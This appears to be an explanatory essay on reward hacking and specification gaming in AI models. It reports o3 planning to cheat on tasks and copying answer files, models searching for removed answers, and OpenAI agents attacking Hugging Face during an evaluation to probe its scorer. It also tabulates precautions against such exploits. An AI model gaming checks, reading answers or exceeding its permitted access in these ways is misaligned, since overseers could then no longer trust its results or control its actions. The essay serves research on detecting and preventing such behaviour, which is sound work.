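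Suppose fog hides the place where the buoy used to be. A boat that goes there, finds no buoy and heads for the finish has made a sensible check, while one that stays and circles for 80 steps has a habit that no longer depends on the points. Gui's models behaved more like the first boat in that run. A researcher could tell a sensible check from a habit more generally by showing the models convincing evidence that the answers are gone and counting how many keep searching.

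METR had the same difficulty with o3. In many runs of one programming task, the model wrongly assumed that the answers were available and tried to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned it in training, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not really be cheating.

Models that exploit a loophole are sometimes looking for something other than an answer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An investigator who checks only whether a model took an answer could therefore miss part of what it was doing.

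### Whether anyone was in doubt about what the designers wanted

Asking why a model went against its designers' wishes makes little sense if they never decided whether they objected to the action. In most of the cases here, they had decided. METR removes successful cheating from its reported scores when it finds it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, and Gui each either wrote down what would count before counting it or set definite rules for counting it.

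After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. METR contrasts this with the agent in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting a loophole.

For this task, we can rule out the explanation that the request left the user's intention unclear, because a reader could work out what the user wanted, and o3 did. Its answers to METR fit Bensinger's description of a genie that knows but doesn't care. METR asked only afterwards, so the answers don't show what the model considered when it made the plan. METR also suggests that a model may treat some tests as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

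METR then ran o3 20 times with each of four additional instructions. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. Instructions changed the behaviour less than in Roth's games, where prohibitions clearly helped. But this result comes from a single task and a model released in 2025.

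On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits did follow the user's intention, contrary to METR's reading of the request. This alone does not show that METR's aim was unsettled, because people can know what they want and express it badly. Roth and colleagues deliberately left such a gap between aim and instructions. They told models to follow the rules of the game but did not say whether the models could read other files. They had already decided to count reading the solution as a hack, so their aim was settled.

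Such gaps make it harder to judge a single action. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. They compare this with a child playing Tower of Hanoi who sometimes puts a larger disk on a smaller one despite having heard the rule against it. Repetition is better evidence that an action was deliberate. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had used the solution file once almost always used it again.

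METR left one task out of its figures because it could not tell whether models were breaking a rule strategically or by mistake. The instructions allowed only a small set of operations, but models often used others, and often scored very highly as a result. They may have learned that breaking this sort of rule leads to higher scores, or they may have forgotten the instruction. If they forgot, they made an error in execution, which neither the scoring rule nor a learned preference for high scores explains.

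Gui had to make some less obvious decisions than METR did. For example, Gui counts it as honest work when a model remembers the original repair from its training data, but as cheating when it searches the computer for the same repair. The distinction makes sense in a test of whether a model can solve the problem with what it has. Outside a test, a programmer who wants a fault repaired may be glad to use an existing repair. A developer who wants one model for both tests and ordinary work has to decide when it may look for an existing answer, and part of the developer's aim is unsettled until then.

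### Training objectives that developers have not published

People who think that designers overlooked something can reply that these comparisons examine the wrong text. Two models may receive the same request, but their developers trained them with different tasks and rewards, and each model's training objective may have implied what that model does. Suppose one developer left the answers accessible in its training tasks and rewarded every solution that passed the tests. Copying the answers would then have earned full reward, and anyone who inspected the tasks could have worked that out. The differences between models would show only that some developers had inspected their tasks more carefully than others.

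This could well be true of some models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code for particular test cases instead of solving the general problem, and that Anthropic has traced this at least partly to training that rewarded it. One cause of the behaviour was therefore a reward that outsiders could not see.

Rewarding an exploit in training does not by itself imply that a model will exploit loopholes everywhere else, as Jose and Stastny's experiment with different prompts showed. So a faulty training reward may explain only why the model learns to exploit the loophole in training. To explain why the habit spreads to other situations, we also need to know how models learn.

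It also has to be possible to refute the reply. If we take every exploit as a sign that some unpublished objective implied it, no result could count against the reply. Developers could make the reply testable by disclosing more about how they trained a model.

| What a developer could disclose | What outsiders could find out |
|---|---|
| The training tasks and scoring programs | Whether they contained loopholes, and whether using them earned reward |
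| Records of rewarded solutions | How often the model exploited a loophole and received reward for it |
| Copies of the model from different stages of training | Whether exploits in new tasks began before or after rewarded exploits in training |
| Repeated training runs with the loophole repaired | Whether the behaviour depends on the loophole, and how much it varies by chance |
| What the staff knew at the time | Whether they had the facts they needed to predict the behaviour |

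METR wants investigations of this kind after serious incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has asked whether investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. Independent researchers would need deep access to answer these questions, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

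Outsiders who already know what a model did can easily pick out a training task that seems to explain it. A fairer test would give them the training tasks, the scoring programs and the facts the developer had at the time, but not the results. They would then predict which loopholes the model would exploit in training and what it would do in unrelated settings.

If the outsiders correctly predicted both the exploits in training and the later behaviour, the developer probably overlooked something it could have worked out. If they predicted only the exploits in training, the rewards would explain where the habit began, and the later behaviour would depend on how the model learned. If they searched thoroughly and found no rewarded exploits, yet the model still took shortcuts in new tasks, a faulty training reward would be an unlikely explanation. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret,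 because the outsiders might have overlooked the same consequence as the developer.

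## Whether more reasoning beforehand would have prevented the surprises

If surprises come from consequences that designers overlooked, careful review should prevent most of them. A reviewer with the rules of the original boat race could have found the plan worth 30 points in a few minutes, before the race began. But if the designers lacked a fact, or training settled something that the text left open, even a year of studying the rules might not tell her what the boat will do. We can test whether surprises come from overlooked consequences by looking at what reviewers find and miss, and at what happens after designers fix the faults.

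### How often careful authors make mistakes

The tests that developers use to compare AI models are useful evidence because the people who write them try to avoid mistakes, and other people check them later. Each test is a specification in the narrow sense, since it combines a request with a rule for scoring the answer. Faulty tests don't by themselves make a model do anything surprising, but they show how often people write rules whose results they would reject.

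*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, describes a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were right but promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. In June it released an update to address errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

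A clearly stated problem implies its answer, so an author who records the wrong answer has overlooked a consequence of the problem. If the problem is ambiguous, calculation can't show which reading the author meant. Epoch AI's totals don't separate wrong answers from ambiguous problems. A reviewer might spot a garbled formula just by reading, but has to work through a long argument to catch a wrong answer at the end of it. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. At five hours each, solving all 350 again would take one person about 1,750 hours, or most of a working year.

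Tests of programming ability have a similar history. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, partly to repair faults in an earlier test. It abandoned the new test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later that year, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because it estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

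Each SWE-bench Pro task describes a change that programmers once made to real software. A model has to write the change itself, and tests check the result. To find broken tasks, OpenAI began with an automatic filter that examined the descriptions, the tests and earlier attempts by models. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the software then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken.

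OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds. A reviewer could in principle find any of them without watching a model attempt the task, but some require more than comparing two documents.

| Fault | Effect | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that are too strict | Correct solutions fail because they differ in some detail that the description never mentions | Compare the tests with the description |
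| A description that leaves out a requirement | Solutions fail for a reason that the model could not reasonably infer | Compare the two, then check whether the surrounding code supplies the requirement |
| Tests that check too little | Incomplete solutions pass | Think of an incomplete solution and work out whether it would pass |
| A misleading description | The model aims for the wrong behaviour | Compare the tests with the description |

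Tests that check too little are the kind a model can exploit. They are also hard to notice, because they don't contradict the description. For 9.4 percent of all the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. The AI agents' review put the figure at 4.1 percent, the largest difference between the two reviews.

The engineers formed a first opinion from the description, the tests and a reference solution, before they looked at what any model had done. That is some evidence that reading the tasks would have been enough to identify the broken ones. But of the 731 tasks, the engineers saw only those that the filter had already picked out, partly by using models' attempts, and they gave their final labels after seeing the other evidence. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set. According to the post, 15 to 24 percent of the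 tasks are unsolvable, including some whose tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose.

FrontierMath is better evidence about careful authors than SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come automatically from the records of software projects. OpenAI explains that the programmers wrote the descriptions and tests in those records for one another, often during long discussions, and never meant them to be complete instructions for a stranger.

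Both audits suggest that a large share of the faults followed from texts that somebody could have checked. But both relied on AI models that have only recently become good enough to help. OpenAI says such faults used to be costly or impractical to find at scale. More reasoning beforehand would have caught many of them, but until recently few organisations could have paid for it.

### Rules that work separately but not together

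Reviewers who check requirements one at a time can miss how those requirements interact. Suppose the boat race has a rule that boats finishing after step 60 lose 5 points, and a timing program that stops recording finishes at step 60. The program that deducts the points may be correct, but it will never deduct any because it receives no late finishes.

In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind in video games. They used AI agents to write 100 long design documents and check them for omissions and inconsistencies. Coding agents then built a game from each document. The researchers listed the rules in every document and recorded which ones depended on others. In one game, for example, the player has to place sensors before a run can start.

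In the 100 games that GPT-5.6-Sol built, 72.4 percent of the linked rules passed when an evaluator read the code for each rule separately. Only 22.7 percent passed when every rule they depended on also had to pass. Such failures compound, so if each rule in a chain of five has an independent 72.4 percent chance of working, all five will work only about 20 percent of the time.

The 22.7 percent figure comes from a diagram of the dependencies, not from play. The researchers had programs play the games to find out how many rules worked. In play, 76.8 percent of the rules whose code had a perfect score were confirmed to work. The other 23.2 percent either failed or never came up in a way that allowed a judgement. Reading also led to the opposite mistake, since 25.7 percent of the rules whose code scored zero turned out to work.

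One failure, in a game called *Grand Atelier 2D*, closely resembles the late boats. A player who submits a poor collection is supposed to fail and lose 12 points of reputation. The code checked quality correctly but accepted only good collections, so no player could submit a poor one and lose the points. In *Siege Deck 2D*, the code for a limit on the player's cards received full marks, but in play the player could collect a reward without giving up a card.

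Lee and colleagues also measured how much it helps to check a rule's prerequisites as well as the rule itself. They had code scores and clear results from play for 2,185 rules, of which 560 had failed in play. Reading each rule separately would have directed an inspector to 398 of these failures. Adding the rules whose immediate prerequisites looked faulty would have raised this to 449, but the inspector would have had to examine 1,114 rules instead of 771. The other 111 failed rules looked sound, and so did their immediate prerequisites.

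The agents that built the games made these mistakes, and the design documents may have been consistent. But the finished code is also something its makers wrote, and in principle it implied what happened in play. Checking each part did not show how the parts would behave together, as in the verified systems whose faults occurred where proven code connected to unproven code.

A further experiment had GPT-5.6-Sol revise its games for the 50 larger designs over two rounds, with one of two kinds of feedback. One came from an agent that reread the design document and the code. The other drew on the researchers' list of rules, recorded scenes from the game and play. After both rounds, the games scored 67.0 out of 100 with rereading and 74.3 with the fuller feedback. Part of the advantage may come from the list of rules, which the researchers also used for scoring. Still, two rounds of rereading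 left mistakes that the researchers could see when they ran the games and recorded their internal state. In *Abyssal Chain*, for example, running out of oxygen should reduce the player's hull strength to 0. The screen correctly showed that the player had drowned, but the recorded hull strength was still 100.

### What repairs achieve

Designers can also make exploits harder without predicting each one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks, such as finding particular records in a large log. Thaman followed the common practice of leaving the scoring program and related files where a model can read them, and did not deliberately add loopholes. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps, when solving the task takes about eight. After Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task as intended.

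Thaman then tested four general precautions, separately and together.

| Precaution | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Changing file names or adding a random code in each run, so that a model can't easily invent results | 5.2% |
| Checking that the model really carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Removing files that the task does not require | 4.1% |
| Keeping the scoring program out of reach and rejecting badly formed answers | 3.8% |
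| All four | 0.8% |

With all four precautions, exploits fell by 87.7 percent, from about one run in 15 to one in 125. The models succeeded at the tasks almost as often as before (82.8 percent of runs, down from 83.2 percent). No single precaution cut exploits by even half, which suggests that the models used several kinds of loophole.

The result gives some support to the view that designers had overlooked something, because anyone who asks whether a model could find the answers will think of removing the file that contains them. But a precaution can work whatever the cause of the behaviour. If a club tows its buoy away, no boat can score by circling there, whether its planner or a habit from training would have led it to try. Gui's models kept looking for answers that had been removed, so a low rate of successful exploits doesn't show that a model has lost the inclination to try.

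Exploits also became more common when the tasks were harder to complete honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory, but left the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average rate doubled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, used them in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of runs on the harder ones, although increases that small could be due to chance. Thaman also warns that the recorded rates are minimums, since the monitoring program may miss new kinds of exploit, and expects precautions to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

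When designers close one loophole, a system may exploit another. Suppose the boat's designers see it circling and forbid it to score from the same buoy twice in a row. It could still earn a point every 4 steps by going back and forth between that buoy and a similar one 4 steps away. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports this problem in tests where models work through a computer's command line. The researchers asked three leading models to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks without seeing the scoring programs. The models succeeded in 409 tasks, or 22 percent, and found different exploits within the same tasks. The researchers conclude that designers have to search for exploits again after every repair.

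Changing the instructions has a similarly partial effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed specifications much less often, but still did so sometimes, when they could decline a task they were unable to do or when their instructions ruled out a particular exploit.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers might also build a machine that allows for gaps in their instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted, not as a definition of it. The evidence is reliable only for the situations she had in mind. If she tested the robot on grass and dirt, her reward probably ranks them correctly, but it gives no information about lava.

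The method starts from an assumption about how people write rewards. A designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the environment she is thinking of. Let *w* be the reward she wrote and *t* a guess at what she truly wants. Let *V*(*t*, *w*) be how good the robot's behaviour in the practice environment is, by the standard of *t*, when the robot pursues *w*. The probability that she would write *w* if she wanted *t* is then

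P(*w* | *t*) = exp(β*V*(*t*, *w*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*t*, *w′*))

where the sum covers every reward *w′* that she might have written. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses a reward that produces the best behaviour. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies this probability by how likely *t* seemed beforehand:

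P(*t* | *w*) ∝ P(*w* | *t*) × P(*t*)

Suppose a boat earns 10 points for finishing and loses a tenth of a point per step. On the practice course, the straight route takes 20 steps and crosses 5 squares of weed, while a clear route takes 32 steps. The designers deduct 1 point for each square of weed. The practice course has no shallows, and the designers do not mention any. The boat starts with three equally likely guesses about what the designers want, and assumes they could have written any of the three as their reward.

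| What the designers might want | Value of the straight route | Value of the clear route | Probability given the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid weed (1 point per square), ignore shallows | 3 | 6.8 | 42% |
| Avoid weed and shallows (1 point per square of either) | 3 | 6.8 | 42% |
| Ignore both | 8 | 6.8 | 16% |

The written reward sends the boat along the clear route, and so would a reward that also penalised shallows. A reward that penalised neither weed nor shallows would send it straight through the weed. With β equal to 1, designers who want to avoid weed would choose the written reward with probability e^6.8 / (e^6.8 + e^6.8 + e^3), or about 0.49, whether or not they also want to avoid shallows. Designers who don't mind weed would choose it with probability e^6.8 / (e^6.8 + e^6.8 + e^8), or about 0.19. Dividing each of the three results by their total gives the probabilities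 in the table. The written reward is therefore evidence that the designers dislike weed, but not evidence about whether people who dislike weed also dislike shallows.

On race day the straight route takes 20 steps and crosses 2 squares of shallows, while a route clear of shallows takes 30 steps. The straight route earns 8 points under the reward as written and the clear route earns 7, so a boat that maximizes that reward crosses the shallows. If the designers do want to avoid shallows, the straight route is worth only 6 points.

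Uncertainty alone does not make the boat take the clear route, because the straight route averages about 7.2 points over the three possibilities and the clear route is worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot prepare for the worst case by choosing the plan whose lowest value is highest. The lowest value is 6 for the straight route and 7 for the clear one, so the boat goes around.

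"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target. The practice maps contained no lava, but 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when they first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because they could mistake lava for the target.

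Of the five explanations for surprise, the method mainly addresses missing facts about the world. The designers do not have to know that there will be lava, only which environments they had in mind. The method helps much less with consequences they overlooked in those environments. In the original boat race, the plan that scores highest under the written reward is to circle for 80 steps and then finish. If the designers had that same course in mind, the method would treat their reward as evidence that they like circling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version in which the robot behaves as if its designer had demonstrated whatever scores best in practice. That makes sense if the designer watched the robot practise and approved, but not if she made a mistake when writing the reward and never checked.

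The method has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, so it may also fail to work out consequences that are too hard for the designers. It can't guarantee that a trained network will learn to pursue the behaviour the calculation selects. It also assumes that a true reward exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes this reward as something the designer "knows implicitly", and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats the written reward as an approximation of a true one unknown to the machine. The boat owners who disagreed about circling had no such reward, and OpenAI may have had none for some of the requests in the stress test of its Model Spec.

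Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that prepares for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including "a giant pot of gold", and that it can't infer a reward missing from the possibilities it considers. If the boat in the example had never considered that its designers might care about shallows, it would have gone straight through. The researchers expect the method to be most useful for asking the designer follow-up questions, which would also give her a chance to make up her mind.

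### Whether makers can answer for what they could not predict

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can control it, but people can't fully control what they can't predict. When a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, its makers can no longer predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly hold them responsible, and that our traditional ideas of responsibility do not fill the gap. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

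His argument is weakest where designers overlooked something they could have predicted. Undecidability does not help makers much either, because they have to answer only for the systems they release, not for every possible program. His argument is stronger for trained systems. Nobody knew how to predict that training GPT-4o on examples of insecure code would lead it to talk of killing humans.

Makers can foresee that they will be surprised, even if they can't foresee how. Suppose a club's AI-steered boat left the course in 3 of 100 practice runs, each time in a different way. The club can calculate that, if the rate stays the same, the boat has about a 60 percent chance of leaving the course at least once in its next 30 races. It can then test the boat for longer, keep swimmers away from the course, fit a switch that stops the engine at the boundary, or decide not to race. If it does none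 of these things and the boat hits a swimmer, the club is responsible for having raced it. Similarly, we expect the owner of a dog that bites to keep it on a lead, even though she can't predict when it will bite or whom.

This reply moves responsibility from the machine's particular act to the decision to use the machine. That decision requires only a rough idea of how often things go wrong and how bad the results could be, which tests can often provide. A developer who has read Thaman's results can't predict which exploit a model will try next, but knows that models try exploits, and more often on harder tasks.

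Such estimates can be wrong, especially when nothing has gone wrong yet. Thaman saw no exploits by the two Claude models on the standard tasks, but calculated that their true rates could be as high as 1.3 percent. Rates measured in one setting may not apply in another, as the harder tasks showed. Developers who don't know whether their tests resemble real use have a reason to release a system gradually, and to keep it out of settings where nobody could undo its mistakes.

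Matthias's argument still applies to harm that no test or earlier case gave anyone reason to expect. We might then ask the makers to pay for the damage without thinking they deserve blame. What counts as a reason to expect harm also changes over time. If AI models can now find faults that were once too expensive to look for, a maker who releases a system without using them to check for such faults has less of an excuse than one who did the same a few years ago.
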